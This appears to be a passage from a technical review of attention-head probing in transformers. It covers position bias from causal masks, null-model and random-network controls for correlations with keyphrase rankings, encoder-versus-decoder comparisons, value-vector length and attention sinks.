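| D is a second occurrence of A | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | 0.87 |

In the first version, the boost has no effect because every topic has only one phrase. B and C score highest simply because phrases in the middle are closer to all the others. In the second, the boost lifts A well above D. In the third, A moves from joint last to first in MPRank. It also ranks first in the null model, where its two occurrences have a combined score of 10.34.

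Correlations over three or four phrases mean very little in themselves, but the example shows what the agreement depends on. An early position helps only through the boost, whereas a single repetition is enough to align the two rankings. Without the mask, the null model still produces the same order, with scores of 8 for A, 4 for C and 1 for B.

Each text in KP20k consists of a title and an abstract, and a paper's main terms often appear in both, so they tend to be repeated and to occur early. On such texts the null model would probably correlate positively with MPRank. Part of the rho of about 0.63 that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 could therefore arise without any knowledge of centrality. We can't work out how large that part is from the formulas alone, because it depends on the real abstracts, and Wu and colleagues report correlations only for trained heads. The null model's correlation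 on KP20k would be easy to calculate, since spreading attention evenly requires only a tokenizer.

Some of their results fit this explanation. The null model's score depends only on the texts, the tokenizer and the formula, so it would be the same for all four sizes of GPT-2, and the best heads of those four models do have nearly identical scores. Those heads are also all in the first two layers. But this is weak evidence, because a simple learned behavior, such as attending to nouns, could also appear early in the network and score as well in a small model as in a large one. The best heads of T5-small and T5-base fit the pattern less well, since they are in the fifth and ninth layers.

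Knowing the scores of all the heads would help. If dozens of GPT-2's 144 heads reach about 0.6, the cause is probably something they share, such as the mask and the formula. If only two or three do, those heads have probably learned something that the others haven't.

### Position bias in trained decoders

Most of the evidence that the tilt towards early tokens persists in real heads, which don't attend evenly, comes from work on deleting unneeded tokens from the KV cache. A popular method, H2O, deletes the tokens with the lowest column sums. *AhaKV* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method favours early tokens even if attention is uneven.

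They assume that the numbers in the query and key vectors are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. All the tokens that a row can access then have the same expected weight in that row. Tokens *j* and *j* + 1 therefore receive the same expected attention from every row after row *j*, but token *j* also receives some from row *j*, where the causal mask hides token *j* + 1. Row *j* divides one unit of attention among *j* tokens, so the expected total falls by 1/*j* from token *j* to token *j* + 1, exactly as in the null model. A head can attend very unevenly in each text and still show this decline on average, provided the unevenness is unrelated to position.

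Gu and colleagues also plotted the column sums of one head in LLaMA2 on a text of 3,600 tokens. The sums declined gradually with position, and H2O deleted a disproportionate share of the tokens after position 1,500. The researchers report similar results for other models.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VEDA*, separate two causes of the bias. One is the number of terms in each column sum, which in a text of six tokens is six for the first token and one for the last. The other is the size of the terms, since the average weight is 1/2 in the second row and 1/6 in the sixth. A weight of 1/3 is below average in the second row and twice the average in the sixth, but it adds the same amount to a column sum in both.

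The strength of the tilt depends on how far back a head attends. If a head always attends to the previous token, every token receives a total attention of 1, except the first, which receives 2, and the last, which receives none. Most heads in a real decoder probably lie between this and even attention. When researchers search 144 heads for the best match, they are therefore also searching many degrees of tilt, and some head is likely to have one that suits the signal. A larger sample of texts doesn't remove this systematic bias.

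Position has a second effect, which builds up over the layers. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied stacked attention layers with a causal mask. From the second layer on, tokens attend to vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens, so the influence of early tokens compounds. They prove that as the number of layers grows without limit, all influence ends up with the first token, whatever the text.

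Their proof leaves out the residual connections, which carry each token's own vector forward. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes them. In this theory, the mask gives more influence to early tokens, while residual connections and position encodings that reduce attention to distant tokens give more influence to recent ones. The combined influence on the last token is often U-shaped, lowest for tokens in the middle of the text.

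Herasimchyk and colleagues compared this theory with the measured influence of each position in ten pretrained models. Five of these use ALiBi, a position encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty for distance from each attention score. For these five, they set the part of the score that depends on the text to zero, leaving only the mask and the penalties, but they measured on real text how strongly each layer mixes attention into the residual stream. For one of the models, Falcon-RW-7B, the distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.03, out of a maximum of 1. Without residual connections, the distance was 0.66.

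So attention that doesn't depend on the words can predict fairly well which positions matter on average. However, averaging over 1,000 texts removes most of the effect of their content, so content may still matter a lot in any particular text. These results also concern influence on the last token through all layers, which is different from a column sum in a single head. Even in a one-layer model, a token can have a high column sum just because more rows contribute to it.

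### Controls

The first control should be to score evenly spread attention the same way as a real head, with the same texts, phrases and formula. If it reaches a rho of 0.6 with MPRank, a trained head's 0.63 is unremarkable, but if it reaches only 0.2, most of the agreement needs an explanation other than position, length and repetition.

Researchers could also divide the attention each token receives by the amount it would receive from even attention. This is what happens to the invented head for "Cats chase grey mice" with its causal mask:

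| Word | Attention received | Expected from even attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2.09 | 2.08 | 1.00 |
| chase | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| grey | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1.41 |
| mice | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

"Cats" no longer ranks first, so the correction has removed the advantage of being early. But it doesn't restore the ranking from the unmasked matrix, where "mice" received the most attention. The mask prevents the other words from attending to "mice", and no rescaling can recover that attention. The ratios for the last few tokens are also unreliable because they depend on very few rows.

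### A fixed window of attending tokens

Gu and colleagues correct the bias by adding up only the last few rows of the matrix, so that every token before this window has the same number of terms in its sum. If attention is even over ten tokens and the window is the last three rows, tokens 1 to 8 each receive 0.34, and only tokens 9 and 10 receive less.

But a window tends to favour late text. In *EMS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute this to position encodings, which strengthen attention between nearby tokens. They calculate both the full column sum and the windowed one, bring them to the same average, and keep the larger value for each token. That may work well for deciding which tokens to delete, but it makes a poor control for probing because a high score could come from either bias.

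Wang and colleagues replace the sum with a vote. A token receives a vote for deletion from each row where its weight falls below a threshold set by the mean and spread of that row's weights. This threshold makes early and late rows comparable, but early tokens can receive more votes than late ones, so the method now tends to delete them first.

### Random weights

A network with random weights has the same architecture as the trained one but has learned nothing. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, explains why attention in a random decoder is close to even. Before training, the dot product of a query and a key is close to zero on average, so the softmax gives each of the *i* tokens that a query can attend to a weight of about 1/*i*. For column sums, a random decoder should therefore give nearly the same result as the formula for even attention.

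The comparison with random networks is still worth running because it needs no training and lets researchers repeat the entire search for the best head on each network.

Chowdhury measured how strongly each position influences the last token in Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer decoder, before and after training. Some inputs were 300-token excerpts from different documents, joined without a separator. Influence was highest at the two ends of the input in both networks, so training can't be the original cause of that pattern. Only the trained network also had sharp peaks where one document ended and the next began, which means training had made it sensitive to these breaks.

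### Shuffled text

What shuffling removes depends on what the researcher shuffles. If we shuffle the signal's scores among a document's phrases, we destroy every connection between the signal and the text, including those that come from length, position and frequency. Almost any head that favours long or early phrases will then beat the null model. Vig and colleagues' shuffled protein matrices had the same weakness.

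A stricter version shuffles the order of the sentences, then recomputes both the attention and MPRank. Length and frequency stay the same, and both rankings reflect the new positions. If the agreement between them hardly changes, it can't depend much on how the text is arranged.

An even simpler test with human keyphrases is to move the title from the beginning of the text to the end. The keyphrases don't change, so a large drop in a head's F1 would mean that much of its success came from position. Texts with the title at the end are unusual, though, so a head might behave differently on them for other reasons. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite a study by Rahimi and colleagues in which position biases persisted after the words were scrambled.

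### Partial correlation

Partial correlation estimates how far two rankings agree once we remove what each shares with a third. If *h* is the head, *s* the signal and *n* the null model, then

$$\rho_{hs\cdot n}=\frac{\rho_{hs}-\rho_{hn}\,\rho_{sn}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{hn}^2)(1-\rho_{sn}^2)}}$$

If a head has a rho of 0.63 with MPRank, and the null model has a rho of 0.8 with the head and 0.5 with MPRank, the partial correlation is 0.44, and most of the agreement remains. If the null model's values are 0.9 and 0.65 instead, the partial correlation drops to 0.14. Both pairs of null-model values are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on figures that can't be worked out from the published correlation.

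In the formula, the partial correlation is zero only if the product of the two values is 0.63. Neither value can exceed 1, so the null model's correlation with MPRank would have to be at least 0.63. If it is much lower, the null model can't explain the whole result.

Controlling for position, length and repetition risks removing too much. Authors put important phrases in the title and repeat them, so position and frequency are good clues to importance. In Boudin's experiments, PositionRank, a graph method that uses both, did best of the three earlier methods on one of the standard measures. A head with a partial correlation near zero might still be good at finding important phrases, but no better than counting words and checking where they occur. Even this may give a causal head too much credit, because the mask favors early tokens whether or not the head has learned to.

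### The dead-salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general case for such controls. It argues that interpretability findings are statistical estimates, and that researchers should report the uncertainty in their findings and test them against networks that lack the supposed mechanism. Doing better than chance is weak evidence, because a random network can often do so too.

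The paper supports this with three experiments on classifiers trained on hidden states. Each compares a pretrained model with 100 randomised versions of it.

| Task | Model | Against guessing | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT-base | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT-base | Much better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
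| Coordinates of places from their names | Pythia-160M | Much better, even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

Random networks do so well because the input already contains much of the information. Even in a random BERT, the word "wonderful" has its own vector, which a classifier can learn to associate with positive reviews. Random layers distort such information but don't destroy it. In the place-name experiment, the randomised versions kept Pythia's trained token vectors. Those vectors alone account for about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and for about 38% after passing through random layers.

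A classifier's accuracy measures what the classifier can extract from the vectors. According to the paper, researchers are wrong to then report that the network has computed that information. The correlation between a head and MPRank can lead to the same mistake, because it measures how well two rankings agree, and some of that agreement may come from the text itself.

According to the paper, a more fundamental problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. A head could match MPRank because it detects central phrases, because it attends to repeated nouns, or because it favours early tokens by the right amount. Testing more abstracts of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations.

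Experiments that intervene in a network can have this problem too. The paper gives the example of a network in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output, so an explanation that includes only one of them predicts the output as well as one that includes both. Forcing a unit to a chosen value can distinguish these explanations. For example, forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0.

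### How strong is the argument?

One can object that a random network isn't much like a dead salmon, because the fish had no information about the photographs, whereas a random transformer receives the whole text and preserves a lot of it. A classifier that finds parts of speech in such a network is detecting information that is really there. The paper largely accepts this. It warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech, and says the relevant quantity is how much the trained model adds. I think this is right, but it makes the random network a baseline to subtract rather than proof that the original finding was an illusion.

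If a trained model doesn't significantly outperform random networks, training may still have added something, because a real difference can be too small for the test to detect. In the sentiment experiment, the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers but never became statistically significant.

Probing heads could also be defended as exploratory. The paper exempts work that only generates hypotheses, and a list of heads that correlate with MPRank would be a reasonable starting point for further experiments. But Wu and colleagues also claim that the models implicitly compute phrase centrality, and this claim needs a null model.

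The argument also applies much less to some kinds of head probing than to others. All three experiments use trained classifiers, which can learn the task themselves, while a head score involves no such training. Random attention is a poor guide to which word depends on which grammatically, and the heads of Htut and colleagues' random BERT scored far below the best trained ones. Column sums are different because they produce a ranking even when attention is spread evenly, and with a causal mask that ranking favours the beginning of the text, where writers tend to name their subject.

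## Why do encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders give different results?

A causal mask favours early tokens whatever a head has learned, so it is an obvious possible explanation for why encoders and decoders score differently. Wu and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 and in the decoders of BART and T5 that agree with MPRank about twice as well as any head in BERT, and they linked this to autoregressive decoders. Kang and Shin, by contrast, found that BERT and GPT-2 scored nearly the same on human keyphrases. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the mask, because the models also differ in several other ways.

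| | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | None | Every layer | Decoder only |
| Training task | Recover hidden tokens, judge whether two passages belong together | Predict the next token | Write out the missing stretches |
| Training text | Books and Wikipedia | Web pages, without Wikipedia | Web pages |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 tokens | About 50,000 | About 32,000 |
| Special tokens in ordinary input | Classification token, separator | None | End marker |
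| Position | A learned vector for each position | A learned vector for each position | A learned number for each distance |

Any of these can change a score. The tokeniser, for example, determines a phrase's length in Wu and colleagues' formula.

### GPT-2 on its own

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads the figure was over 97%. The causal mask alone can't explain this, because spreading attention evenly over the visible tokens would give the first token an average of only 14% in a 28-token sentence, about the average length in their data. Vig and Belinkov suggest that tokens attend to the first token by default when nothing elsewhere is relevant to the head, and they excluded attention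 to it from their analysis.

BERT's heads often use the separator in a similar way, but GPT-2's first token is an ordinary word. In Wu and colleagues' texts, it is the first word of the paper's title, and their formula doesn't exclude it, so the phrase containing it probably ranks near the top for many GPT-2 heads. But this affects only one phrase per paper, so it can't produce a rho of 0.63 by itself.

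Vig and Belinkov also measured how much of each head's attention connects grammatically related tokens. The best head, 4-11, scored 42%. It attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text, and 42% of neighbouring tokens in these sentences are grammatically related, so always attending to the previous token would give the same score. The measure pools all relations, which hides heads that specialise in one relation, such as the subject heads that later work found in the same model.

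Some of GPT-2's heads seem to suit its training task. At the "B" of "BWA" in "Baptist World Alliance (BWA)", head 10-10 attends to the part of the name that helps predict the next piece of the acronym. Such a head would be less useful in BERT, whose input usually includes the rest of the acronym. But Vig and Belinkov left BERT for future work, so they didn't show that it lacks such heads.

### Four families in one study

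In *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, Jo and Myaeng (2020) compared seven models from four families: GPT, GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA. ELECTRA is an encoder-only model that learns to spot tokens that another network has swapped in. Jo and Myaeng took each head's output vector for a single token, rather than its attention weights, and trained a classifier to predict properties of the whole sentence from that vector. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a classifier that combines the outputs of a model's 12 best heads.

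| Task | BERT-base | GPT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Singular or plural subject | 88.2 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 38.3 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| Top-level phrases of the sentence | 84.2 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| Are two neighbouring words swapped? | 88.3 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| Are two clauses swapped? | 74.6 | 70.2 | 67.6 |

GPT and GPT-2 have the same mask and training task, yet their scores differ by up to 3.5 points. BERT and GPT-2 differ by less than that on the first four tasks. BERT has a clear lead over both decoders only on the two tasks about swapped text. Access to the words on both sides may well help a model detect a misplaced word.

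The choice of token could also explain the lead. For BERT and ELECTRA, Jo and Myaeng used the classification token. BERT is trained on pairs of passages, which prepares this token to represent a whole input. For GPT and GPT-2, they used the last token, whose representation is trained to predict the next word.

Accurate heads were usually in similar places in models of the same family. On the task of telling whether the subject is singular or plural, GPT models had many fairly good heads, while BERT models had a few very good ones. ELECTRA-large was an exception within its family. Its best heads on most tasks were in the lower layers, and the overall pattern looked nothing like that of ELECTRA-small or ELECTRA-base, although all three have the same training task and no causal mask. A difference between BERT and GPT-2 in where the best heads are is therefore weak evidence about the effect of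 a causal mask.

### Translation encoders and cross-attention

In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained seven encoder-decoder models to translate from English and built a tree from each of the 48 heads in each encoder. They used a vocabulary of 100,000 whole words, so they had no word fragments to merge. They supplied the correct root for the trees and scored them on the English sentences of PUD.

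In six of the models, the best head had an unlabeled attachment score between 35.1 and 38.9. The English-Turkish model reached only 31.8, but it was trained on about 206,000 sentence pairs, compared with 51 million for English-Czech. A chain that links each word to the next scores 35.1, and the best trees mostly follow this pattern. Limisiewicz and colleagues' best single BERT head was also just above a chain, at 37.2. Encoders trained to translate and encoders trained to recover hidden words therefore score about the same. The training task may matter little here, but every score is so close to the chain's that the test had little chance of revealing a difference.

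Raganato and Tiedemann studied only attention within the encoder. Cross-attention links the text a model writes to its input, so it calls for a different kind of signal. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes work by Juraska and colleagues on models that turn a list of facts into sentences. They found several patterns in the cross-attention weights that indicate whether the output mentions a given fact. When the decoder copies a fact word for word, for instance, the largest weight across all heads of its first layer indicates the mention.

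Cross-attention also has no causal mask, so its scores are not automatically biased toward early tokens. However, a researcher has to choose an output text before computing any score, and a different summary of the same article would give different totals.

### Brain activity as the outside signal

The most recent comparison of encoders and decoders in this group, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025), uses brain scans of six adults reading 243 short sentences. The study covers eight encoder-only models (which Parra calls bidirectional), eight decoders, and three protein models as controls.

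For each layer and head, Parra fitted a linear regression that predicts brain activity from the model's numbers, using four fifths of the sentences. Parra then correlated the predictions with the recorded activity for the remaining fifth, repeated this for all five splits, and divided the average by an estimate of the highest correlation possible with such noisy recordings. The best decoder layer scored 0.65 and the best encoder layer scored 0.46. The protein models scored at most 0.03, while the worst language model scored 0.23.

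Parra repeated the procedure with all position vectors set to zero, and also with only the attention weights instead of the layer and head output vectors. In the encoders, the attention weights scored low without position information and only marginally higher with it. Position information raised the scores moderately in the decoders, mainly in clusters of heads in the deeper layers of larger models such as GPT-2 XL.

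Parra's design doesn't show that the mask makes decoder attention more brain-like, because the method of reading the model changes along with the mask. Parra represented a sentence by the classification token in encoders and by the average of all tokens in decoders. The models also differ in size, with up to 2.7 billion parameters in the decoders and 550 million in the encoders. Attention matrices vary in size with sentence length, and Parra doesn't explain how to turn them into a fixed set of numbers for the regression. If length affects those numbers, it could contribute to the scores.

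Parra attributes the decoders' greater dependence on position to their lack of access to later words, and suggests that encoders can infer position from the context on both sides. This is hard to reconcile with how attention works, because without position vectors an unmasked encoder computes exactly the same classification vector for "cats chase mice" and "mice chase cats". A decoder still has some information about order, because the mask lets each token use only earlier ones. Based on the mask alone, we would expect a larger drop in the encoders. Parra removed the position vectors from trained models without retraining them, so the drop may mainly reflect how badly each network handles an input it never had in training.

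### Same data, different training tasks

Better-controlled comparisons exist for hidden states. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained networks with the same source text, architecture and initial weights on three tasks: translation, predicting the next token, and recovering hidden tokens. The networks' representations differed much more between tasks than between runs of one task with different initial weights. Translation and recovering hidden tokens gave the most similar representations. Neither of those two networks uses a causal mask, but both also focus on the current token, whereas the third is trained to predict the next one. Voita and colleagues point out that either difference could explain the result.

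Voita and colleagues measured a token's influence by preventing all other tokens from attending to it in one layer and checking how much the others' vectors changed. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in every layer of the next-token network and in the first layer of the translation encoder, but not in the lower layers of the network that recovered hidden tokens. They suspected that the hidden-token network learns not to rely on single tokens because its training replaces some of them at random. When they randomly dropped input tokens while training the other two networks, the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared there too.

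Rare tokens often belong to technical terms, which are often key phrases. GPT-2's heads might therefore match a ranking of phrases better than BERT's because BERT was trained on deliberately corrupted text. This is only a possibility, since influence isn't the same as attention received, but it would explain some of the gap without reference to the mask or centrality.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) reports another learned difference, in the matrix formed by multiplying a head's query and key matrices. This matrix determines the score between any two tokens. In encoders it tends to be symmetric, so the score from one token to another is close to the score in the opposite direction. In decoders it is directional, and its columns, which correspond to the token that receives attention, dominate its rows. A decoder head may therefore give certain tokens higher scores whichever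 token is attending, and column sums would detect this. The paper derives both tendencies from the training objective and finds them in models of text, sound and images. However, the models it compares differ in both mask and objective.

### Are encoders local and decoders global?

Wu and colleagues explain their result by claiming that, in general, training on hidden tokens favours local relations, while next-token prediction can teach a model long-range ones. They cite Clark and colleagues, who studied BERT, and Vig and Belinkov, who studied GPT-2, but neither paper compares the two kinds of training.

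Attention distance doesn't clearly separate BERT from GPT-2. BERT has a head that links a pronoun to an earlier mention, often across several words. GPT-2's attention spans the greatest distances in its deepest layers. Its head 5-1 covers 14.2 tokens on average because it links words in repeated phrases, but many other GPT-2 heads attend mostly to tokens close to the current one.

Comparing distances between encoders and decoders would also need a correction for the decoder's causal mask. In a text of *L* tokens, evenly spread attention covers an average distance of (*L*² − 1)/(3*L*) without the mask and (*L* − 1)/4 with it. For 28 tokens, these averages are 9.3 and 6.8. An encoder head could therefore have a longer average reach than a decoder head without having learned anything about distant relations.

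Voita and colleagues' comparison is a fairer test of the claim and gives it little support, though it examines hidden states rather than attention. They measured how much a token's vector reflects the words next to it. In the network trained to recover masked tokens, this dependence grew up to the second layer and then declined, so the vectors did not become steadily more local. In the network trained to predict the next token, the vectors lost information about the previous word and gained information about the next.

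Agreement with MPRank would be poor evidence for it anyway, since MPRank itself gives the most weight to links between nearby phrases.

### The unused half of BART and T5

The encoder and decoder of BART or T5 share a tokeniser and training text and are trained together, but only the decoder has a mask. Wu and colleagues used only the decoders' self-attention. If T5's encoder heads also reached a rho of about 0.6 with MPRank, BERT's low scores would have to come from something specific to BERT. If they reached only 0.3, the mask would be a much more likely cause, although the encoder and decoder also do different jobs. Huber and Carenini have already extracted discourse trees from BART's encoder, so the comparison is feasible.

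It is also unclear what the decoders received as input. Wu and colleagues write that they fed each text into the model, but an encoder-decoder has two inputs. The documentation for UCLA NLP's *DeepKPG*, the paper's accompanying code, covers training and keyphrase generation but mentions no script for the attention analysis. The decoder must have received the abstract in some form, since its self-attention could not otherwise assign weights to the abstract's phrases. If the encoder received the abstract as well, every decoder layer after the first self-attention step had access to the whole text through cross-attention, including the fifth and ninth layers, which contain the best heads of T5-small and T5-base respectively.

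BART and T5 get similar scores, with T5's best heads matching MPRank slightly better than BART's. T5's decoder, unlike BART's, had little training on complete texts, so a whole abstract is an unusual input for it. If the correlation came from skills that a decoder learns by producing whole documents, we would expect BART's best heads to match MPRank better.

### How to isolate the mask

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) released Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, in *Seq vs Seq*. The two models in each pair have the same shape and were trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. At 150 million parameters, for example, each has 22 layers with 12 heads per layer, so a search for the best head has 264 candidates in both. The suite also includes over 200 training checkpoints per model, and probing them would show when a difference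 between the heads first appears.

Weller and colleagues compared the Ettin models' task performance and gender bias. A straightforward next step would be to score the heads of each encoder and its paired decoder against MPRank. If the gap seen between BERT and GPT-2 did not appear in these pairs, its likely cause would be data, tokeniser or special tokens. If it did appear, either the attention mask or the training task could explain it, because Ettin's encoders and decoders differ in both.

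*ENTP* (2024) shows how to separate the effects of the attention mask from those of the training objective. It trains an encoder to predict the next token by recomputing attention from scratch for every prediction, with no mask among the tokens so far. This takes far more compute than ordinary training, but it pairs next-token prediction with unmasked attention, which standard encoders and decoders do not.

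| | Recover hidden tokens | Predict the next token |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | BERT, Ettin encoders | ENTP |
| Causal mask | – | GPT-2, Ettin decoders |

If data and model size were held constant, comparing models within the right-hand column would isolate the effect of the attention mask, and comparing models within the top row would isolate the effect of the training task. The empty cell matters little, because recovering a hidden token from the left context alone is nearly the same as predicting the next token.

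It takes less compute to remove a trained decoder's mask and continue training. Weller and colleagues did this for 50 billion tokens, with a task in which the model predicts each hidden token from the position before it, much as a decoder does. They also turned encoders into decoders. Conversion didn't remove all the differences between the two types. On a test of logical inference between sentences, an encoder with 400 million parameters still beat a converted decoder with 1 billion. Heads might likewise keep patterns they learned before conversion, so an unchanged score afterward wouldn't prove that the mask is irrelevant.

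Researchers can test the mask's effect on first-layer heads without a new model, because the mask doesn't change those heads' queries and keys. They can impose a causal mask on BERT's first-layer heads, as with "Cats chase grey mice" earlier, and recompute their agreement with MPRank. BERT-large's best head is in that layer, with a rho of 0.35. If the mask alone raised the best score there to around 0.6, it would account for most of the gap. Removing the mask from GPT-2's first layer is equally easy, but the result is harder to interpret because training never shaped the scores that its heads give to later tokens.

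### Newer designs and closed models

According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention variants, causal attention has become the dominant design for large language models. But the heads in current decoders often differ somewhat from those that Clark and colleagues studied.

In many models, several heads share keys and values to save memory. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 32 heads but only eight sets of keys and values. Each head still has its own queries and attention matrix, so the usual scores work. But heads that share keys are less independent, so the model's total of 1,024 heads overstates the number of separate candidates.

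Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, derives the keys and values of all heads in a layer from one compressed vector per token. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) scored the 192 heads of a model with this design on short passages from children's stories. It found five induction heads, all in layer 12, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found them spread over several layers in ordinary transformers. The paper's hypothesis is that sharing one compressed vector makes it efficient for these heads to be in the same layer. Five heads in one model are weak evidence for that, but the result is a reason not to assume that a known type of head will appear in the same layers in a different architecture.

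Other models limit most layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. This changes the null model. With ten tokens and a window of three, if attention is spread evenly, the first token receives a total of 1.83, the second 1.17, the third to the eighth 1 each, and the last two 0.67 and 0.33. The window removes most of the tilt towards early tokens, so researchers need a separate baseline for each type of layer. In long documents, a windowed head also can't compare phrases across the whole text.

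Some models don't use softmax attention in most of their layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, three out of four layers instead keep a fixed-size summary that they update with each token. These layers don't produce positive attention weights that sum to 1. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct how much each earlier token contributes, but those numbers can be negative, and their column sums no longer mean the same thing. The usual form of attention-head probing therefore applies only to the remaining quarter of the layers.

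Outsiders can't do any of this with closed models. Computing an attention matrix requires the weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their strongest models as services that return text. Weller and colleagues note that many details of the best language models are now unpublished, so outsiders often can't even tell which kind of attention such a model uses.

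## Does a high attention weight mean that information is used?

A high attention weight doesn't guarantee that the model uses a token's information. The token's contribution to the head's output also depends on its value vector, and that output may have little effect on the model's prediction.

### Long and short value vectors

Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.8 and "cat" a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 3). Multiplying each vector by its weight gives a contribution of (0.08, 0) from "the" and (0, 0.6) from "cat". The contribution from "cat" is 7.5 times as long, even though its weight is a quarter as large.

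Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much this matters in BERT-base. They took each token's value vector after multiplication by the layer's output matrix, *f*(*x*), and multiplied its length by the attention weight:

$$\lVert\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert=\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

In an average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths is 22% of their mean, so the attention weight alone is often a fair guide to how much a token contributes to the head's output. But in one head of the second layer, the longest vector is 13 times as long as the shortest.

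For the separator, attention weight and vector length have a Spearman correlation of −0.69, so its vector tends to be short where it gets a lot of attention. For tokens other than punctuation and special tokens, the correlation is only −0.06. Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank. Attention received therefore tends to overstate the contribution of common words and understate that of rare technical terms. Wu and colleagues compared MPRank with attention weights alone, so including vector length could raise or lower the agreement they found.

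In one test, multiplying attention weights by vector length made them match reference word alignments more closely. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models and linked each English word to the German word with the largest cross-attention weight. In the best layer, these links had an error rate of 29.8%. Using weight times length instead lowered it to 25.0%, which was better than one standard alignment program (28.4%) but worse than another (21.0%). The largest weight had often fallen on tokens with short vectors, such as the end-of-sentence marker.

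Length is still an incomplete measure. Two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel out, either within a head or between heads.

### Why separators attract attention

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to the separators, although attention spread evenly over all tokens would give them only about 1/64. One explanation Clark and colleagues considered is that the separator might collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use. If so, it should attend broadly to the passage, but over 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other separator.

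Clark and colleagues favored the explanation that a head attends to the separator when its usual function does not apply. In head 8-10, the direct-object head, for example, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Their gradient measurements also show that, from layer 5 on, small changes in attention to the separator would barely alter BERT's prediction error. Because the separator's vectors are short, as Kobayashi and colleagues found, a head can put nearly all its weight on the separator and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

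Researchers now call such a token an attention sink. In decoders it is usually the first token, which in many models is a special start token. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) found that 99% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B gave the first token an average weight above 0.3 on 64-token texts.

Sinks can mislead a test that picks the most-attended word. If a head puts 0.97 of its attention on the sink, 0.02 on one word and 0.01 on another, a test that ignores the sink picks the word with 0.02, even though the row is nearly inactive. Column sums are less affected if the sink's column is removed, as in Kang and Shin's method, because an inactive row then adds little to any other token's sum unless the researcher rescales the row.

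### What causes sinks

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax forces every row to sum to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute must still put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for an artificial task. Each sequence contains a start token, ordinary tokens with random content and one trigger token. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

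A single-layer model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the start token at every later position except the trigger. If it gave noticeable weight to an ordinary token at one of those positions, that token's value vector would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, but the model needs the same vector to pass on the token's content at the trigger. The theorem is weaker for models with several layers, where at least one layer must have a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without a sink by replacing the softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and doesn't make the weights sum to 1.

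This explains the need for a sink, but not why the first token so often becomes one even when it is an ordinary word. Kiya and colleagues point to the causal mask, which makes the first token attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector. Other tokens usually get a mixture of several tokens' value vectors. To test this explanation, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0 to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Changing the position signal in the first token's key had little effect.

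Softmax may not fully explain attention sinks. Ran-Milo writes that sinks do not appear in models based on Mamba, a design that updates a running state instead of using softmax attention. But *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports one in Falcon-Mamba-7B, where the first token receives the largest share of attention weights reconstructed from the model's calculations. This result relies on an adapted version of the usual measure, so it may not be quite the same phenomenon. The training objective also matters. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) removed almost all of the sink from a very small model by changing only that objective.

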